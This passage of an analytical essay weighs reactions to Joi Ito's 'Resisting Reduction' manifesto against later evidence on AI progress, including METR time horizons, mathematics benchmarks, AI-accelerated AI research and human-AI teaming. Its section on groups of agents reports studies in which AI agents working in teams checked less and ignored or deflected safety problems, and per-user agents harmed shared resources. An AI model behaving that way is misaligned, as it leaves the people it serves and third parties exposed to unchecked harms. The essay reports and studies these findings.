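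Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, agreed with the main point of Ito's *Wired* article but wanted to replace "systems" with "networks". Downes thinks a system implies a direction and a built-in goal, whereas a network works like an ecosystem and tends towards equilibrium, if it tends towards anything. The change would deprive Ito of one of the strongest places to intervene, because goals rank near the top of Meadows's list. It would also make the slowdown he predicts look more natural than he has shown it to be. Zhang's warning that "the network is not identical to the commons" applies here too, since a network can settle into an equilibrium in which a few companies own most of it.

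Other winners wrote about smaller systems. Cathryn Klusmeier traces the networks that connect so-called non-communicable diseases, and so questions the line medicine draws between communicable and non-communicable illness. Vafa Ghazavi considers the limits of "moral mathematics", according to the description of Arista and colleagues' book. Snoweria Zhang reads "Snow White" as a story about AI, with the queen's mirror as the smart device. Jaclyn Sawyer writes about what social workers can contribute to systems built on data, according to MIT News.

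### Readers defend reduction

Boing Boing endorsed the manifesto twice, with reservations. Its writer found much of it "abstract and hard to lay hands on" but felt that Ito was "onto something", and offered a more practical test, which is whether a system fails well. A system passes if people can audit it, discuss what they find and act together on it. The writer's example of a system that fails badly was the TSA, whose secrecy makes its faults hard to describe and therefore hard to fix. The scanner that Costanza-Chock describes belongs to the same agency. Openness doesn't guarantee that people will find faults. The writer mentions Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed in OpenSSL, widely used security software whose code anyone could read. The test improves on the manifesto because an outsider can check whether audits exist, whereas nobody can yet check whether a system is flourishing.

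A search for replies to the manifesto by researchers who take superintelligence seriously found none. The most direct defence of their position came from anonymous readers on Boing Boing's forum. One took reductionism to mean only that an orderly layer lies beneath the mess, and that simple rules applied many times produce complicated behaviour. This reader then put a dilemma to Ito. If computers can't understand complex systems as people do, then the brain must do something that no computer can, and Ito should say what. If instead no machine can be much more intelligent than a person, then evolution happened to reach the maximum with cells that fire about 100 times a second and send signals at about 120 metres a second. A circuit that switches a billion times a second is ten million times faster than those cells.

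Ito could answer that neither people nor machines can predict such systems far ahead. The reader anticipated this answer and objected that nobody could then know what behaviour to want from a machine. That goes too far, since a sailor who can't predict the wind can still correct the boat's course when the wind shifts. But machines can also correct course, often faster than people, so this reply defends participant design against the objection without giving any reason to think that people will stay ahead of machines.

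Ito and the reader also mean different things by "reduction". Ito objects to treating a few measurable quantities as everything that matters, while the reader defends the view that nature has an orderly foundation. The airport scanner has the wrong categories even though every atom in it obeys physics. Another reader, who came closer to Ito's meaning, argued that people who reject all reduction come to suspect every model, can't tell a good one from a lousy one, and so give way to "whatever sophist has the slickest slide deck". Costanza-Chock's demand for better audits supports this argument, which is probably the most damaging criticism the manifesto received. In describing the 2021 book, the publisher concedes much of it by saying that simplification is sometimes useful.

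Readers also asked whom Ito was arguing with. One pointed out that "Singularitarian" could mean the philosophers who worry about unfriendly AI or the corporations that will build it, many of which showed little concern. In the thread under Boing Boing's *A new draft of Resisting Reduction* (2017), a reader agreed that some people treat the singularity almost as a religion, but asked why Ito had left out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both were already working on the danger that a singularity might destroy everything people value. The omission matters because these researchers accept much of the forecast but reject the complacency that Ito attributes to its believers.

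Another reader in the December thread rejected the idea that "Singularity thinking" causes the pursuit of profit. This reader argued that thinking does not happen outside people and that the fault lies with the specific people who make the decisions, and suggested replacing "thinking" with "powerful people". Ito would presumably reply that new executives with the same beliefs and incentives would make much the same decisions.

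### The Media Lab's own ethics work

Ito's manifesto is a reading in an open casebook called *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The casebook has almost the same name as an initiative that the Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022), the initiative had raised $26 million by 2017. The donors were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Luminate, a foundation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group.

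Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, after Ito's first apology over Jeffrey Epstein. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits. In Ochigame's account, companies accept either no regulation or required technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, but they oppose restrictions or bans on a technology. Ochigame also argues that research on making algorithms "fair" encourages governments to settle for technical adjustments.

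Ochigame's main example concerns S.B. 10, a California bill to end cash bail and expand the use of algorithms that score how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded and the Media Lab had joined, asked its academic members to help with a statement on the bill. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated risk scores as a technical problem that better data could solve, while their own research had led them to oppose the scores altogether. Arrest records are a poor guide to what people have done, because they also reflect where the police look. The final statement added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

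The researchers urged Ito to leave the partnership. He agreed with much of their complaint and told a hedge-fund billionaire that the group would "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in. If the account is accurate, it supports the reader who blamed powerful people, because Ito already had the right ideas about this technology and those ideas didn't change what his institution did.

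The dispute also exposes a gap in Ito's theory. He had proposed that the public help train and audit machines that decide on bail, but a coalition of grassroots groups wanted no such machines and declared that "a person's freedom should not be reduced to an algorithm". Their refusal is a clear example of resistance to reduction, yet participant design offers little guidance on when to refuse to build a system, because it is about how to shape one from within.

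Ochigame's account of the bail dispute is fairly strong because it quotes emails, and Ito did not respond to requests for comment. The larger claim, that a corporate lobby shaped a whole academic field, rests on a pattern of funding and appointments that could have other explanations. Ochigame concedes that some of the research is useful, and that none of the partnership's major firms sold bail software. Downes suspected that such influence is common well beyond ethics. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue*. None of this refutes the manifesto, because who funded Ito doesn't affect whether its arguments are sound. For the same reason, the wealth of the singularity's believers, which Ito counts against their forecast, doesn't make that forecast wrong.

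### Chosen essays and single cases

The winners' agreement that reduction is dangerous carries little weight, because entrants had to engage with the manifesto. Their objections deserve more weight, since writers hoping for $10,000 from Ito's laboratory and its partner had no obvious motive to call his central idea narrow. However, judges who want a lively debate may also reward criticism.

A single case can also support some claims better than others. Costanza-Chock's experience in Detroit proves that a working security system can mark a harmless body as a threat because of the categories it uses. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to count alarms across many kinds of passengers, much as Buolamwini tested many kinds of faces. But no number of such cases would show how fast AI is improving or where its growth will level off.

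## What has been measured since 2017

### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are and does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

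On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's results for two of Anthropic's Claude models. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

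| Model | Date of METR's result | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 17.5-fold in the 15 months after GPT-5, or just over four doublings. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year. Growth has therefore sped up, and the series shows no sign of the slowdown in the upper half of Ito's S-curve. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours at the high end of the likely range.

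METR did not fit an S-curve because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings, as with the two growth curves compared earlier. Its data therefore can't rule out a later ceiling.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date of a milestone by a little over four months.

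Each doubling of task length can also require a different gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth since GPT-5, which happened above that range.

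### Tests with a ceiling

In July 2025 the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer separated the best models.

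Scores on such a test must flatten, because no model can score more than 100 per cent. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its ability minus the problem's difficulty. As x rises from −3 to 0, 3 and 6, the score rises from 5 per cent to 50, 95 and 99.8. Ability grows by the same amount each time, but the last step adds fewer than five points. Ito gives this formula for the S-curve in his dissertation, and here it describes the test scores while ability grows without limit.

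METR had the same problem with its own tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that the newest models failed relatively few of them, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Unsolved problems are a better test at this level than problems with known answers, which can run out. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The problems solved that autumn included the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all.

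In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions, which is roughly 6 per cent of everything the model tried. Both this count and the earlier one cover only mathematics, where a computer can often check a proof step by step, and both depend on which problems people choose to attack.

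### Work without an answer key

AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. METR's November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

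These results give some support to Ito's remark that more computation does not make people more intelligent. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a few quantities can measure success, and a forecaster who looks only at those tasks is being reductive in Ito's sense. But judgement is improving too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", though METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

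Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the institute's own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam found that the longest tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

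If progress on real work were only delayed, a 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is also slower. That conclusion is less certain than the gap itself, because employees may give harder requests to better models, and some requests may be impossible for anyone.

The wider economy has changed more slowly still. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, 2026). That was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, and at that rate output per hour would take 33 years to double. The economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, which Axios attributed partly to investment in AI (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace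 in third quarter*, 2026). Such investment, in new data centres for example, counts towards output before it makes anyone more productive.

Productivity figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy. But they are a poor measure of what the models can do, because they also reflect everything else that affects output, and firms may take years to reorganise around a new tool.

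### AI in AI research

AI progress could accelerate, rather than slow as Ito expected, if better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of this so far. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

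In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR put the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI had probably caused most of this, and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

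An intelligence explosion requires each gain to bring further acceleration, so a one-time doubling in the speed of progress is not enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The first step was much stronger than Davidson had thought, but the second is less certain because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up means that a shortage of computing power does not block acceleration from the start, though a shortage could still limit progress later.

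Davidson therefore came to think it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. The loop depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, and METR's report is the first substantial evidence for that thesis from inside a leading company. The report covers one company over one year, so it can't show how long the effect will last.

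### People and machines together

Ito used chess to argue that people and machines do better as a team, and Nicky Case developed the idea in *How To Become A Centaur* (2018), an essay for the *Journal of Design and Science*. The essay starts with Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year held a game in which people and computers played as teams, or "centaurs". In a 2005 online tournament, centaurs beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone. Case explains that grandmasters were good at long-term strategy while computers could look ahead through millions of moves, so each made up for the other's weakness.

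Case knew that computers might catch up on strategy too, and took hope from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance on all possible problems. But the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern. If all sequences of three coin tosses count equally, two heads are followed by tails as often as by heads, so no rule can predict the third toss correctly more than half the time. Real problems have patterns, so a machine could beat people at every task they care about without violating the theorem.

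Whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two depends on how well the person judges when to overrule the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and a doctor in 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the doctor always chose the right answer when at least one of them had it, the pair would be right in 97 per cent of cases. If the doctor followed the AI in a random four-fifths of cases and their own judgement in the rest, the pair would be right in 86 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone.

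In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, before the current generation of models. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. Case's chess example fits the first situation, and as AI improves, more tasks fall into the second.

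*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are out of date. The study still supports Ito's advice to consider people and machines as one system, because testing the models alone did not predict how badly people would do when using them.

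Human-AI pairs can also succeed in routine use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI helped radiologists, but it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

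Case also hoped that pairing people with AI would solve a moral problem by making sure that AI shares human goals. None of these studies tested that, because they measured whether answers were right or wrong. A person who approves whatever a machine suggests has little influence on its goals.

According to a 2026 post on his website, Ito now works with an AI agent that sorts his bookmarks, summarises his meetings and maintains about 4,300 linked notes, while he keeps editorial authority. The post describes the agent and the notes as "one system", which is close to extended intelligence. It also describes the agent improving its own set-up by studying other people's designs, with Ito approving the changes. But the agent, jibot, signed the post, so it is better evidence of how Ito uses AI than of what he thinks about it. The post doesn't mention the singularity or compare his work with and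 without the agent.

### Groups of AI agents

Ito also argued that a complex system behaves in ways that its parts do not. Two studies from November 2026 tested this with groups of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and ignored or deflected problems more often.

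In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users share resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This can happen if, for example, taking one more unit gives the user who takes it a benefit of 1 but causes a loss of 2, split equally among all four users. An agent that serves only that user takes the unit, because the user gains 1 and loses 0.5, while an agent that serves all four leaves it, because the group would gain 1 and lose 2.

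Both studies support Ito's diagnosis, because testing a single agent would have missed the problem. They give less support to his claim that such systems are unknowable, since anyone who knows the incentives in the example can predict the result. They also fit poorly with "Humility over Control". In the first study, group chats and mutual criticism, which resemble participant design, did not reliably help, but appointing a safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. However, the groups consisted of programs working on set tasks, whereas people in real institutions can protest, bargain or leave.

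### Two later accounts of AI's course

Two works from April 2025 make more specific predictions than Ito did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and predicts that AI's effects will unfold over decades, because companies must turn new methods into reliable products and people must then reorganise their work around them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

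The second forecast at first looked too fast. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 25 minutes, and a commenter on tdo's page noted that the curve from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. Another commenter said the best score on a standard coding test was 75 per cent, while the scenario had it at 85 per cent by the end of the month. By November 2026, Mowshowitz interpreted METR's report on Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of the scenario.

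The evidence so far favours *AI 2027* on the speed of AI research and *AI as Normal Technology* on the use of AI elsewhere. Naam found that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100, and American productivity has not risen sharply. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. But 20 months of data can't confirm a forecast that covers decades, and the most important prediction in *AI 2027*, the arrival of superintelligence, is not due for another year.

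Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ito thinks institutions shape what a technology does. They explain a technology's slow spread by factors researchers can measure, such as reliability and the time firms take to change, whereas Ito relied on an analogy with nature. His picture of a self-reinforcing Silicon Valley is closer to *AI 2027*.
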